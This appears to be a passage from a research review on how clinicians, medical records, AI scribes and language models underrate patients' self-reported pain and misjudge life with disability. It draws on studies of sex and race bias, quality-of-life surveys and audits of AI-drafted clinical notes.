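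Experiments without a self-report have produced conflicting results. *Medical student perceptions of gender and pain* reviews nine studies, eight of which concluded that a patient's gender influenced how students perceived pain. In two, students rated women's pain lower than men's in otherwise identical cases. The ninth study used a video of a gender-neutral-looking child and changed only the name, which made no difference. A name may be too weak a cue, or students may judge children differently from adults.

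Practising doctors have shown the opposite bias. *The relationship between different facets of empathy, pain perception and compassion fatigue* reports that about 1,200 physicians rated women's pain slightly higher than men's. The difference was small (0.17 of a standard deviation), and female physicians in particular gave women higher ratings. In *An Eye Tracking Investigation of Pain Decoding*, observers who watched videos of people in pain gave men and women similar ratings overall, but rated older adults with dementia as being in more pain than younger adults. Age or illness therefore seems to have influenced their ratings more than sex did.

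Clinicians may also doubt women's pain in ways that pain scores don't capture. *International perspective on healthcare provider gender bias in musculoskeletal pain management* found six articles on how a patient's sex affects clinicians' assessment of pain in muscles, bones and joints. The articles generally describe clinicians as more likely to see women's pain as exaggerated, emotional in origin or less urgent, especially when an examination finds nothing. In one study, however, clinicians found women credible when they reported greater pain. Clinicians may record such doubts in the patient's notes even when the pain score doesn't change.

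The results on treatment are more consistent, though there are exceptions too. Young and Matthews cite an emergency-department study in which women and men had similar pain scores, but 60% of women received a painkiller compared with 67% of men. For opioids, the figures were 45% and 56%. Women also waited longer.

Schmidt and colleagues found nearly the same pattern in 106,888 patients treated by German air-rescue crews between 2012 and 2025. The average pain score on arrival was 4.94 for both sexes. The crews gave a painkiller to 62.0% of women and 66.9% of men, and an opioid to 50.0% of women and 57.1% of men. Women were less likely to get a painkiller whether their recorded pain was mild, moderate or severe. The gap was about five percentage points for both male and female doctors, so male doctors alone probably don't explain it.

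Much of the gap in opioid use is explained by injury. Men were more often injured (61.4% of their cases, compared with 51.4% of women's), and injury raised the odds of receiving an opioid about two and a half times. The raw figures imply that women's odds of getting an opioid were about 0.75 times men's. After Schmidt and colleagues adjusted for injury, severity of the emergency, age and the doctor's sex, the ratio was 0.905. The remaining difference is real in so large a group, but modest for any individual patient.

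It is also unclear how doctors got from the recorded score to the decision to treat. Schmidt and colleagues suggest that doctors may rely more on their own impression of the pain than on the patient's number. That would be a form of underrating that doesn't appear in the record. But women and men had similar scores again when the crews handed them over to the hospital, with 1.2% of women and 1.0% of men in severe pain. Women may have needed less medication for the same relief, or doctors may have recorded scores that made their treatment look successful.

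This difference between rating and treatment matters when choosing training labels. A model trained to reproduce the pain scores in the German records would be unlikely to learn to score women lower. But a model trained on who received an opioid could learn that women need opioids less, even if every pain score in the records came directly from the patient.

Several studies have measured how long patients wait for pain relief. In *Time to Analgesia Provision for Abdominal Pain Presentations in the Emergency Department*, women waited a median of 16 minutes longer than men for a first painkiller, despite minimal differences in pain scores and final diagnoses. *Retrospective Analysis of Disparities in Timing of Prehospital and Emergency Department Pain* found that women waited 13% longer after adjustment for first pain score, urgency and how they had arrived. But within age groups, the gap was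 5% among older adults and a statistically insignificant 1% among younger ones. The overall gap is larger than the gap in either age group, which suggests that age accounts for part of it. Older patients waited longer, and a larger share of the women were probably old.

Adjusting for differences between patients can reverse the result. In *Sex Disparities in Opioid Prescription and Administration on a Hospital Medicine Service*, women on general medical wards received more opioids than men, but they also reported more pain and more often had cancer or another painful condition. Once the researchers adjusted for these differences, women were less likely than men to get an opioid and received smaller amounts, although the two groups left hospital with similar prescriptions.

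The results also depend on which drug is measured. *Unequal Relief*, a study of emergency patients with heart-related chest pain, found that men had higher odds of receiving morphine, but use of fentanyl, another strong opioid, did not differ significantly by sex. So a study of morphine alone could find undertreatment where doctors had only chosen a different drug. Schmidt and colleagues also cite emergency-department studies that found no sex difference in painkiller use, or more use among women.

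*Measured treatment differences between sexes and genders* (Veenhuizen and O’Malley, 2026), a broader review led from the University of St Andrews, covers how health systems treat men and women but includes very little about pain. It collected 41 papers published between 2018 and 2023. Of the 38 that only analysed past patient records, 33 found a statistically significant difference in treatment between the sexes. Fifteen of the 41 papers came from heart medicine, where women were generally less likely to receive invasive procedures. Only one paper looked at opioids for pain. It found that emergency crews had 0.90 times the odds of giving them to women as to men, almost the same as the adjusted German result.

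Veenhuizen and O'Malley excluded experiments with invented patients and studies of clinicians' attitudes, so their review cannot show whether clinicians rate women's pain lower. They note that some differences in treatment favoured women, who were more likely to receive dementia drugs, for instance, and that others may reflect what patients wanted. Among people with Parkinson's disease who did not go on to have a brain implant, women had more often turned it down themselves. Nine of the 38 record studies did not adjust for other differences between the patients.

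### When the same score means different pain

Comparing patients with the same self-report is valid only if the score means the same thing in each group, a property called measurement equivalence. *Characterization of Clinical Symptoms by Race Among Women* studied women about to start chemotherapy for early breast cancer. Black women reported less fatigue, distress and despair than white women, and other measured differences between the groups did not fully explain this. Black women may actually have felt better, or they may have interpreted the questions differently or played down their symptoms for fear that racial bias would affect the doctor's decisions about their treatment.

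Suppose a Black patient whose pain is an 8 out of 10 reports a 6 because she expects the doctor to doubt her, while a white patient whose pain is a 6 reports a 6. The doctor rates both at 5. The doctor has underrated the Black patient's pain by three points and the white patient's by one, but a comparison with their self-reports would show a one-point gap for both.

The error can also go the other way, if one group uses higher numbers for the same pain. The Michigan comparison also depends on Black and white women using the scale in the same way. If the Black women understated their suffering on the questionnaires, physicians missed even more of it than the odds ratio of 1.56 implies. If they chose high ratings more readily than white women did, the true gap is smaller.

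## Do outsiders also misjudge quality of life?

Outsiders often seem to misjudge life with a disability or long-term illness, rating it as worse than the people living it do. When clinicians misjudge pain or nausea, they usually make the opposite mistake and rate it as too mild.

A man with a spinal cord injury might tell his doctor that his shoulder pain is an 8 out of 10 and that his life is good. A doctor who underrates both his pain and his quality of life would put the pain at 5 and assume that his life is miserable. The first mistake could leave him without a painkiller. The second could count against him if he later gets pneumonia and someone has to decide whether to put him on a ventilator. A model that learned from such doctors could make both mistakes too. Developers couldn't fix both by making the model assume that patients are generally worse off, because that would bring its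 pain ratings closer to the patient's but move its quality-of-life ratings further from his.

### What disabled people and doctors say

For *The disability paradox* (1999), Albrecht and Devlieger interviewed 153 people with disabilities. Of those with moderate to serious disabilities, 54.3% said their quality of life was good or excellent. Albrecht and Devlieger called this a paradox because most outside observers would think these people led undesirable lives. Still, nearly half of this group did not call their quality of life good, and the interviews were better suited to finding out how people explain their answers than to estimating how common each answer is.

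The main evidence on doctors' views is a national survey by Iezzoni, Rao and colleagues, reported in *Physicians’ Perceptions Of People With Disability And Their Health Care*. They drew random samples of US physicians from seven specialties, including family medicine, neurology and orthopaedic surgery, and 714 replied between October 2019 and June 2020 (a weighted response rate of 61%). They asked how the overall quality of life of people with "significant disability" generally compares with that of people without one, on a scale from "a lot better" to "a lot worse", and 82.4% of the physicians chose "a little worse" or "a lot worse". Many had close experience of disability, since 36.2% said that they or a family member had a significant disability. The sample left out rehabilitation specialists, who might have answered differently.

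Some of the 82.4% of physicians may have been right, because "a little worse" may be true on average, at least for some disabilities. *Self-rated health and quality of life in adults attending regional disability services* reports interviews with 427 people at disability centres in Ireland. The 247 with an intellectual disability rated their quality of life higher than the general population did, while the 180 with a physical or sensory disability rated theirs lower. A physician who had the second group in mind would have answered the American question correctly. The American survey did not ask whether physicians' views affected the care they gave.

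It is fairer to compare patients' and clinicians' answers about the same condition. Gill (1999), in *Facts About Disability and 'Quality of Life'*, cites a 1994 study of people with high-level quadriplegia, meaning paralysis of the arms and legs after an injury high in the spine. In that study, 86% of them rated their quality of life as average or better, but only 17% of emergency doctors, nurses and technicians expected to do so if they had the same injury. Gill helped the campaign group Not Dead Yet compile these figures for its argument against assisted suicide, so the selection was not neutral, but a gap of 69 percentage points is hard to dismiss. Some of the gap could come from how people understood "average", since a paralysed person may compare himself with other paralysed people. The study could also only include people who had survived and were willing to answer.

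*Surrogate Wars*, an article about disputes over life support, reports that 92% of people with a spinal cord injury were glad to be alive, while 18% of physicians imagined they would be glad to be alive with such an injury. The article credits these numbers to the survey by Iezzoni and colleagues, but the survey's published methods and results contain no such question. The numbers are similar to the 1994 figures and may come from the same study.

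### Adaptation, changed standards or a failure of imagination

Suppose a woman rates her life 8 out of 10, loses the use of her legs, and two years later rates it 8 again, when her doctor would have guessed 4. She may have adapted, so that her life really is about as good as before. Her standards may have changed, so that she now gives an 8 to a life she would once have called a 6. Or the doctor may have failed to imagine her life properly. The first and third explanations are compatible, because the doctor may have failed to imagine how well she would adapt. The main dispute is over whether her second 8 means the same as her first.

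Researchers call such changes *response shift*. The term covers changes in a person's standards, in what she values, or in what she takes "quality of life" to mean. If the woman now compares herself with the other patients in her rehabilitation unit, comparing her 8 with a healthy person's 8 is misleading. But if she has come to care less about hiking and more about her friends, her life may be as good as it was, judged by what matters to her now. Correcting her score for every kind of response shift would therefore remove some real adaptation.

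There is some evidence for changed standards. *Residual Cognitive Capacities in Patients With Cognitive Motor Dissociation*, an article about brain-injured people who are aware but cannot show it by moving, cites research in which people spontaneously rated their health against that of others their age. People also answered differently when they knew the survey was addressing them as patients. Even so, the article concludes that changed standards cannot be the main reason for the gap. It gives more weight to the *focusing illusion*, in which healthy people imagining a disability think about what would be different, such as using a wheelchair, and forget everything that would stay the same, such as dinner with friends or arguments with a brother. They also underestimate how far people adapt.

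Patients' ratings carry information about their health too. *What underlies the difference between self-reported health and disability after stroke?* mentions an earlier study in which over 70% of stroke survivors, most with some remaining disability, called their health good or excellent. In other research it cites, such ratings predicted how well stroke survivors would function later and whether they would return to work. This is good evidence against patients just claiming to feel better than they do. It is weaker evidence against patients having changed their standards for good health, because if every survivor rated their health one step too high, the ratings would still rank them correctly.

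Studies that follow the same people over time give a better idea of how fully they adapt. *An investigation of the longitudinal trajectory patterns of health-related quality of life*, an Australian study, summarises earlier research in which becoming disabled lowered people's well-being, for some over the long term. People disabled when young or old tended to report steeper falls than those disabled in mid-life. The lasting falls show that adaptation has limits, but they also count against the idea that people lower their standards until any life scores well, since the falls would then be temporary.

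The diagnosis alone may also be a poor guide to quality of life. In *The illusion of paradox*, Koch (2000) questioned whether it is a paradox that many disabled people report good lives, and suggested that social support, money, outlook and ways of coping could explain it. If so, two people with the same injury could have very different lives, and an observer who knows only the injury would misjudge at least one of them.

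*A Matter of Taste?* also challenges the idea of the paradox. It studies people with ALS, a disease that gradually paralyses the body, who live with a feeding tube. Albrecht and Devlieger had proposed that people judge their lives overall by weighing up the good and bad. The ALS study argues instead that, when asked about their quality of life, people describe the good things they can still experience. They don't compare themselves with how they were before, and they treat the disability as one of the "facts of life". Constant pain, fatigue and being unable to communicate are different because they get in the way of having good experiences at all.

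If that is right, outsiders overestimate the harm of lost abilities, which people often learn to live with, and underestimate the harm of pain, which can spoil the rest of life. A high quality-of-life score would also be no evidence that someone is comfortable, since a person in severe pain may still call her life good because of her grandchildren.

The ALS study warns against using functioning, meaning what a person can physically do, as a measure of quality of life, but doctors sometimes do so. *Surrogate Wars* recounts testimony to the Texas legislature from Melvileen Klein, whose mother was on life support. Klein said the physician who chaired the hospital's ethics committee thought five simple questions could settle the matter, starting with whether her mother could feed herself.

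This evidence best supports the explanation that outsiders fail to imagine what living with a condition is like. Patients do adapt, but not completely. It is still unclear how much changes in patients' standards for judging their lives contribute.

### What tests of language models have found

Health economists often need a number for how good or bad a state of health is. This *health-state value* is usually 1 for full health, 0 for being dead, and negative for states that people consider worse than death. Many countries base their official values on surveys in which members of the public imagine being in each state. A language model could produce such values very cheaply, but it is hard to find any study that compares a model's values with those of people living in the states.

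The closest evidence comes from *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs* (Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave 2,907 Americans and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 the same pairs of short life stories and asked which life they would prefer. The stories varied in details such as income and age at death, and some included a sentence saying that the person had been in good health until any final illness. That sentence affected GPT-5.4's choices between 3.6 and 4.7 times as much as people's, depending on whether the model reasoned before answering.

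The ratio means little because the estimate for people was too imprecise to distinguish from zero, so it is weak evidence that the model treats poor health as ruining a life. Overall, GPT-5.4 matched people well. Its choice predicted a person's choice better than another person's did (a correlation of 0.33 against 0.22). For disability, though, matching people could be a problem. Most members of the public are outsiders too, so a model that reproduced their preferences perfectly would also reproduce their misjudgments about life with a disability.

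*AccessEval* (Panda, Agarwal and Patel, 2025) tested whether models give worse answers when a question mentions disability. The researchers wrote 234 ordinary questions and nine versions of each that mentioned a type of disability, then put them to 21 models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Another model graded the quality of the answers, and automated tools scored how positive they sounded and how favourably they portrayed people. For healthcare questions, the answer to the disability version scored at least 5% worse than the answer to the original on quality in 43% of pairs, on tone in 56% and on portrayal in 51%.

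These percentages sound worse than they are because they count how often an answer got worse, not by how much. If the scores varied at random, close to half of the pairs could still come out worse. Panda and colleagues did find a systematic drop on all three measures when they statistically tested one small model's answers about visual impairment. But the tool for tone uses a list of positive and negative words, so an answer may score as negative just for naming the difficulties that someone asked about. Outright errors, such as recommending captions to people who cannot see, are more convincing, but they show a failure to understand what disabled people need rather than a tendency to underrate their quality of life.

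Who grades the answers also matters. *DisaBench* (2026), another test of how models treat disability, relies on people with relevant lived experience, and its developers deliberately did not release an automated grader. The argument for this approach resembles the argument for self-report. If outsiders misjudge disabled lives, a model trained largely on outsiders' writing is a questionable choice to judge whether an answer does the same. In *DisaBench*, the rate of harmful answers varied by type of disability. Neither test asked models to estimate anyone's quality of life.

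Such misjudgements could do the most damage near the end of life. *Large language models perpetuate bias in palliative care* (Akhras, Antaki and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o in July 2024 with 100 provocative questions and 84 pairs of cases that differed only in the patient's ethnicity, age or diagnosis. Three palliative care physicians graded the answers and marked bias in 33% of their ratings for the provocative questions and 26% for the paired cases. In the paired cases, their most common concern was that an answer might lead someone to withhold care.

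One question was whether patients over 85 with cancer pain should see a specialist, given that pain comes naturally with age. GPT-4o recommended the referral but agreed that pain can be a natural part of ageing, and all three physicians objected. GPT-4o's answer was closer to playing down pain than to exaggerating misery. The study did not test disability as such, and GPT-4o is now an old model.

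Models can also define disabled people's needs too narrowly. In Poland, official boards decide whether someone needs constant or long-term help from another person, which affects what support the family can get. In *Language Models Reproduce Human Reductionist Bias and Decision Inconsistency*, Wodziński, Wodzińska and colleagues (2026) gave invented cases of autism, ADHD and similar conditions to 18 physicians, 17 psychologists and seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The models and physicians granted this help less often than the psychologists did. They mostly took "basic life needs" to mean survival and self-care, and gave less weight to communication and social contact.

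The study was small, with seven models and 35 volunteers, and the people in the cases were fictional, so nobody can say which group was right. But a model that reads "basic needs" this way is judging quality of life by functioning, much like the chairman in Texas. Doing so can produce opposite errors. A man who cannot feed himself may seem to have a life not worth living, while an autistic woman who can feed herself may seem to need no help.

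The most direct comparison with patients' own answers is in *Conversation as Measurement in Clinical Encounters* (Chen, Mau and colleagues, 2026). Patients at ear, nose and throat clinics had filled in 273 questionnaires about their voice, cough or swallowing, usually shortly before seeing the doctor. Each questionnaire had ten questions, scored from 0 to 4 (worst). The researchers gave GPT-5 the transcripts of the visits and had it fill in the same questionnaires, leaving a question blank if the conversation contained no evidence for an answer.

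GPT-5 left 63% of the questions blank. When it answered, its scores were on average 0.39 points milder than the patient's, or about a tenth of the scale. The gap was largest for cough (0.70) and smallest for swallowing (0.13). Individual scores were off by about one point on average, some too mild and others too severe. One of the researchers checked 120 of the model's scores and blanks against the transcripts and found all of them justified, so GPT-5 was probably not misreading the conversations. Patients may have said less aloud than they had reported on paper, or the model may have scored cautiously, but the study can't distinguish between these explanations.

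For voice problems, the blanks were most common on questions about social and emotional effects, such as feeling handicapped or left out of conversations. For swallowing problems, GPT-5 often had no information about pain or whether the patient still enjoyed eating, but it had more about the effort of getting food down. Conversations with doctors seem to reveal more about what a patient can do than about how the illness has affected her life.

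Chen and colleagues therefore found underestimation, and no sign that the model exaggerated misery as outsiders do when they judge life with a disability. But the model had little chance to exaggerate, because it was supposed to leave a question blank when it had no evidence. A better test would give a model only a diagnosis, such as a spinal cord injury, and require it to answer every question on a quality-of-life questionnaire. Researchers could then compare its answers with those of people who have the injury, and its pain ratings with patients' own, to find out whether the same model underrates pain and exaggerates the misery of disability.

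## How much of what patients report reaches the medical record?

Suppose a woman comes to her annual check-up with knee pain that is 7 out of 10 and keeps her awake at night. Before a model trained on medical records can learn about the pain, she has to mention it, the clinician has to write it down, someone usually has to enter a diagnosis code, and the researchers who build the dataset have to include the note or the code.

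Information can disappear at each step. A patient who rates her knee pain 7 out of 10 and loses sleep over it may spend the whole visit on her blood pressure and never mention the knee. If she does mention it, the clinician may write only "knee pain" and leave out the rating and the lost sleep. The code for knee pain doesn't record severity, and a dataset built only from codes omits anything recorded only in the note.

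Most studies compare whether a symptom appears at two points on the path from patient to record, not how bad it was. A missing code is therefore not the same as a doctor rating a patient's pain as a 6 when the patient rates it a 9. The doctor may have examined a painful knee carefully but entered a code only for blood pressure. A model that treats the missing code as a sign that nothing hurt would then underestimate the patient's pain.

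### From questionnaire to code

In *Comparing Patient Self-Reported Symptoms and SNOMED/ICD-10-CM Codes*, Castro, Crookes and colleagues (2023) compared patients' questionnaires with clinicians' codes at 427,329 annual and new-patient primary care visits. The visits took place between 2019 and 2021 at Mass General Brigham, a large health system in Massachusetts. Patients answered the questions online in the five days before the visit or on a tablet in the waiting room.

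Patients reported most symptoms more often than clinicians coded them, but clinicians coded anxiety and depression more often than patients reported them. The table lists eight of the 14 symptoms. Its last two columns show how often the questionnaire and the code matched at the same visit, which you can't tell from the totals alone.

| Symptom | Patient reported it | Clinician coded it | Reports with a matching code | Codes with a matching report |
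|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint pain | 28.5% | 7.7% | 18% | 67% |
| Sleep problems | 21.8% | 7.1% | 15% | 45% |
| Headaches | 15.0% | 6.2% | 24% | 58% |
| Constipation | 8.9% | 0.7% | 3% | 38% |
| Chest pain | 4.0% | 1.8% | 23% | 51% |
| Suicidal thoughts | 0.9% | 0.02% | 2% | 66% |
| Anxiety | 11.2% | 17% | 46% | 30% |
| Depression | 9.5% | 10.7% | 37% | 33% |

Fewer than one in five reports of joint pain came with a code for it. The figure for chest pain is hardly better, although doctors have good reason to take chest pain seriously, so a missing code is weak evidence of how worried the doctor was. Clinicians enter codes to bill for the visit and to keep the patient's problem list up to date, and a chest pain that turns out to be a strained muscle may not need a code for either purpose. Of the patients who reported suicidal thoughts, 98% had no code for them, but their doctors more likely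 wrote about the thoughts in the note, or entered a code for depression, than ignored them.

White patients left the questionnaires blank before about 34% of their visits, Black patients before 47%, and patients who did not speak English before 58%. For those visits, a dataset can contain only the clinician's account of how the patient felt.

### Why anxiety and depression go the other way

The last two columns of the table are evidence against the idea that clinicians underrate pain and overrate unhappiness. Out of every 100 visits, about 11 patients reported anxiety and 17 had a code for it, but only about five had both. Clinicians entered no anxiety code for more than half of the patients who reported anxiety, and most patients with a code did not report anxiety that day.

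Patients' reports and clinicians' codes differed partly because they measured different things. Most of the symptoms came from a simple checklist, but Castro and colleagues took anxiety, depression and suicidal thoughts from the GAD and PHQ, two scored screening questionnaires that cover recent weeks. A patient presumably counted as anxious or depressed only if her score was high enough. The clinician's code often records a long-term diagnosis. Someone who has taken an antidepressant for years and now feels well would correctly have both a low score and a code for depression.

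A study of AI note-taking in the same region gives this some support. In *Psychiatric Documentation and Management in Primary Care With Artificial Intelligence Scribe Use*, Castro, McCoy and colleagues (2026) examined 20,302 annual visits. Only 5% of patients scored 10 or more on the PHQ-9, a common threshold for depression, but between 9% and 12% had a depression code at the visit, depending on how the clinician took notes. Between 17% and 20% already had one from the previous two years. Practical reasons probably add to the difference. A doctor needs a diagnosis to justify renewing an antidepressant, but doesn't need a code to recommend an over-the-counter painkiller. Some patients may also have told their doctor about feelings they would not put on a form, but the data can't show whether they did.

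The reversal disappears in other settings. *The multifaceted impact of anxiety and depression on patients with rheumatoid arthritis* compares 1,015 patients' answers with their rheumatologists' forms. Of the patients, 38.4% reported anxiety or depression. The rheumatologists recorded it for 17.7% and missed it in 70% of the patients who reported it. In Britain, *Recording of patients’ mental health and quality of life-related outcomes* (Carreira, Williams and colleagues, 2022) found 118 women with abnormal anxiety scores in a postal survey. General practitioners had recorded a drug for anxiety or depression in the past two years for only half of them.

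So the higher totals in primary care seem to come mostly from old diagnoses that stay on the record. A model trained on these codes would be fairly good at identifying patients who have ever had depression, but much worse at identifying those who feel depressed today.

### What the free text keeps

Clinicians write down much that they never code. *Physician Awareness of Knee and Hip Pain* studied 748 patients of Austrian general practitioners. Of the 306 who said they had had knee pain in the past four weeks, 51.3% had it mentioned in their doctor's records. The figure for hip pain was 47.1%. Both are far higher than the 18% of joint pain reports that had a code in Massachusetts, though the countries and the questions differ. The Austrian patients had heart disease or were at risk of it, so their doctors may have been focused on other problems.

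*Predictors of Concordance between Patient-Reported and Provider-Documented Symptoms* covers 99 chemotherapy patients at a large cancer centre in the American Midwest. On the day of their treatment, the patients reported which of 13 symptoms they had had in the past week. The researchers then used software called NimbleMiner to search every note from the week before to the week after, including records of phone calls, and mark each symptom as present or absent. In an earlier check against notes annotated by people, the software had found about 88% of the symptoms.

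Patients' reports matched their notes on whether a symptom was present in 40% of cases for swelling, the lowest rate, and 66% for itching, the highest. These are poor results, because two sources that marked symptoms at random would also match fairly often. Swelling appeared in the notes of 62% of patients, more than three times the share who reported it, and at those rates chance alone would produce agreement of about 42%.

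As in the Massachusetts codes, the notes mentioned sleep problems and fatigue less often than patients reported them. Fatigue was the patients' most common complaint, at 80%. Agreement between the notes and the questionnaires was below 50% for both symptoms. But the notes mentioned pain more often than the questionnaires did, 74% against 53%. This may be because clinicians who treat cancer routinely ask about pain, and because the notes covered up to two weeks while the questionnaires covered one. A note can mention pain without recording how severe the patient said it was, so clinicians in this study may still have underrated the pain they wrote down.

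The odds that a patient's report matched the notes on at least seven of the 13 symptoms were 3.2 times as high for men as for women. Women also reported more symptoms, and the researchers suggest that women may have ticked boxes for symptoms they did not raise with the clinician. The study had 99 patients and used a statistical method chosen to avoid missing possible effects, which made false alarms more likely, so the result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

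Asking patients to fill in a form may even lead clinicians to record less in their notes. Castro and colleagues (2026) cite earlier work in which notes contained fewer depressive symptoms when patients had completed the PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire. Clinicians may see no reason to write down what is already in the system. A model trained only on the notes would then miss symptoms that patients had reported on the form.

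### Notes that doubt the patient

Clinicians can also record a patient's report accurately but cast doubt on it. Mary Catherine Beach of Johns Hopkins University noticed this while studying pain treatment for people with sickle cell disease. Clinicians would record a patient's pain as 10 out of 10 and add details that "would undermine the credibility of that reported pain level", she told AJMC in *Electronic Health Records Suggest Racial Bias in Assessment of Patients’ Claims* (2025).

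In *Racial bias in clinician assessment of patient credibility* (2025), Beach, Harrigian and colleagues measured how common this was by searching 13,065,081 notes that 12,027 clinicians wrote about 1,537,587 patients between 2016 and 2023. The notes came from one five-hospital health system in the mid-Atlantic United States and covered emergency medicine, internal medicine, surgery, and obstetrics and gynaecology.

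The researchers looked for two kinds of doubt. Clinicians can question a patient's sincerity by using words such as "claims", "insists" and "adamant", or by mentioning drug-seeking. They can question her competence to describe her illness by calling her a "poor historian", a traditional phrase for someone who gives a confused account. A word search was not enough, because the same words can have nothing to do with belief. "He insists he has stopped drinking" casts doubt on the patient, whereas "he insists on being seen by a cardiologist" only makes him sound demanding. So at least two people read each of 2,337 excerpts containing these terms and decided which were about credibility. The researchers used most of the excerpts to train a small language model to make the same distinction, and it was right 92% of the time.

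The model found doubting language in 0.82% of notes, with unadjusted rates of about 0.7% for notes on white patients and 1.1% for notes on Black patients. After adjustment for age, sex, insurance, addiction, severe mental illness, department and the clinician's level of training, the odds of such language were 1.29 times as high for Black patients as for white patients. The gap was wider for doubts about competence (odds ratio 1.50) than for doubts about sincerity (1.16). Black patients were also less likely to be called a "good historian" (0.82). Hispanic patients had the same overall odds of doubting language as white patients, and Asian patients had lower odds (0.85).

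In contrast to the pattern for other terms, clinicians used "drug-seeking" and similar phrases less often about Black patients than about others, after adjustment. Beach and colleagues suspect that clinicians know the stereotype and avoid the words. If so, clinicians may still doubt Black patients without using those words, and software that searches for particular words will miss that doubt.

Nobody checked whether the doubted patients were telling the truth, so the study doesn't show how often the clinicians were wrong. Some patients may also have been called "poor historians" because the clinician took a poor history. Still, it is hard to see why Black patients would give less reliable accounts than white patients with the same insurance, diagnoses and type of department. Poor communication by the clinician would also be a problem.

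The figure of 0.82% depends heavily on what counts as doubt. Lee, Aysola and colleagues (2024), in *Race and Ethnicity and Clinician Linguistic Expressions of Doubt*, found expressions of doubt in 71% of 54,936 admission notes from three hospitals. Their definition included words that attribute a statement to the patient, such as "reports", "denies" and "states". "Reports" and "denies" each appeared in about 42% of notes, while "claims" appeared in 0.27%. Even with this broader definition, the odds that a note expressed doubt were 1.21 times as high for Black patients as for white patients.

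The narrower definition seems better for finding disbelief. Doctors routinely learn to write "patient denies chest pain", and Beach and colleagues left such words out because they often express no doubt. Lee and colleagues suggest writing "she took all her medications" in place of "she reports taking all her medications". For pain, dropping "reports" could obscure who made the rating. A later reader, or a developer looking for self-reports, can tell that the number in "reports pain of 9" came from the patient, while "severe pain" could be anyone's opinion. Researchers can directly test whether a language model gives the patient's number less weight when a note uses "insists" instead of "reports".

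### Can automatic note-taking repair the loss?

AI scribes record and transcribe a visit, then draft the note for the clinician to correct and sign. Their drafts might keep more of what patients say than notes clinicians write themselves, because scribes don't get tired or run out of time to type.

A transcript captures only what someone says aloud. In an August 2026 study, Chen and colleagues had GPT-5 fill in patients' questionnaires from transcripts of their visits. They had transcripts of 439 visits to four doctors, totaling 134 hours, and could match 245 of the ear, nose and throat visits to questionnaires about voice, cough or swallowing. The conversations contained no evidence for 52% of the answers about swallowing, 66% of those about voice and 67% of those about cough.

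Where GPT-5 did give a score, the researchers measured its agreement with the patient using weighted kappa, which penalizes small disagreements less than large ones. Kappa was 0.508 overall (0.488 for voice, 0.527 for cough and 0.539 for swallowing), about halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

These conversations with specialists were about the symptoms on the questionnaire and lasted 18 minutes on average, so a hurried check-up may well reveal less. But patients who had just filled in the questionnaire may not have wanted to repeat themselves. The researchers had no perfect transcripts to check against, so the transcription software may have dropped some remarks without anyone noticing. Unless it dropped a great many, though, a scribe that wrote down every word would still miss much of what these patients had reported on the questionnaire.

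AI scribes used in real consultations are selective as well. In *Ambient scribe in general practice*, van Linschoten, van Loon and colleagues (2026) observed 12 Dutch general practitioners in 535 consultations, some before they started using a scribe and the rest after. With the scribe, the section for the patient's account was 15% longer and the treatment plan was 57% longer, but the notes contained 20% fewer symptoms. The doctors said they had to correct nearly every draft, so either they overlooked the missing symptoms or they did not think them worth adding. The two sets of consultations involved different patients, though adjusting for the type of complaint did not change the result.

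The Massachusetts study of annual visits suggests the opposite. Castro and colleagues had GPT-4o score each note from 0 to 10 for psychiatric and related symptoms in six areas. Notes drafted by an AI scribe scored higher in all six than notes written without a scribe. In the area that includes fear, anxiety and sadness, the average was 2.05 with an AI scribe and 1.57 without one, although the patients' own depression scores were almost identical. Length alone doesn't explain the difference, because human scribes' notes were even longer than the AI's but scored lower. However, a language model may find symptoms more easily in text that another language model wrote.

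The extra detail in the notes did not lead to more depression codes. Clinicians entered one at 9% of visits with an AI scribe and 12% without. The adjusted odds that they would diagnose depression, prescribe an antidepressant or refer the patient for psychiatric care were also lower with the scribe (odds ratio 0.83). Clinicians were not randomly assigned to use the scribe, so early adopters may simply have coded differently. If the scribe did cause the drop, introducing it would reduce the amount of depression recorded in datasets built from codes while increasing it in datasets built from notes.

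Smaller comparisons haven't settled whether AI or clinicians write fuller notes. In *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, raters scored 18 pairs of notes, each pair covering the same appointment. They gave the AI's notes 4.56 out of 5 for thoroughness and the clinicians' notes 3.94, though the clinicians' notes were slightly more accurate. *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes* reports omissions in all six scribes it tested and overly general wording in three. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, physicians who reviewed the AI's drafts of their own notes found an accidental omission in 18% of the drafts. The true rate is probably higher, since a physician who has forgotten a remark won't notice that the draft omits it.

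The most detailed audit, *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), comes from researchers at a company that evaluates AI systems. They ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial scribes. AI models searched the 565 resulting notes for errors, then tried to refute each one. At least one serious error survived in 31.3% of notes. A physician on the research team and an independent clinician each checked a separate sample of the surviving errors, and together they upheld 32 of 33.

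Some of the errors make a patient sound healthier than she is. In one case, the doctor found a patient's knees swollen and red, but the note recorded that the patient denied any swelling or redness. In another, the doctor told a patient to get in touch urgently if she suddenly gained weight, but the note put this with the instructions for a routine appointment. Other errors exaggerate, as when a note recorded that symptoms disturbed a patient's sleep, although nobody in the consultation had mentioned sleep.

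Omissions made up 23% of the errors, compared with 54% to 86% in earlier audits. Fox and colleagues show that the strictness of the reviewer can account for differences of that size, since the share of notes they counted as faulty ranged from 28% to 97% depending on the standard they used. Many of the omissions they confirmed concerned allergies, medication or the diagnosis. They sorted the errors into 17 groups, none of which consisted of pain or other symptoms recorded as milder than the patient had described. The audit did not compare severity scores, so it can't rule out a small, consistent understatement of severity, but it gives no sign that scribes share clinicians' habit of recording a 9 as "moderate".

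AI scribes, like clinicians, translate what patients say into medical language. In *Clinician and simulated patient perspectives on ambient AI scribes in psychiatric consultations*, a clinician asked whether the patient could hear any voices, and the scribe wrote that the patient "denied auditory hallucinations". The clinician was pleased, but the next person to read the note can't tell what the patient was asked or how she answered.

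Notes written by clinicians are also an imperfect standard. A companion paper, *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), compared 98 clinician-written notes from two public collections with transcripts of the same consultations. All 98 differed from the transcript in some way that mattered. In the larger collection, 56% of the discrepancies were missing facts. Many of these omissions may have been deliberate, since a good note should be shorter than the conversation. But developers who grade an AI scribe by its resemblance to such notes will teach it to leave out the same things.

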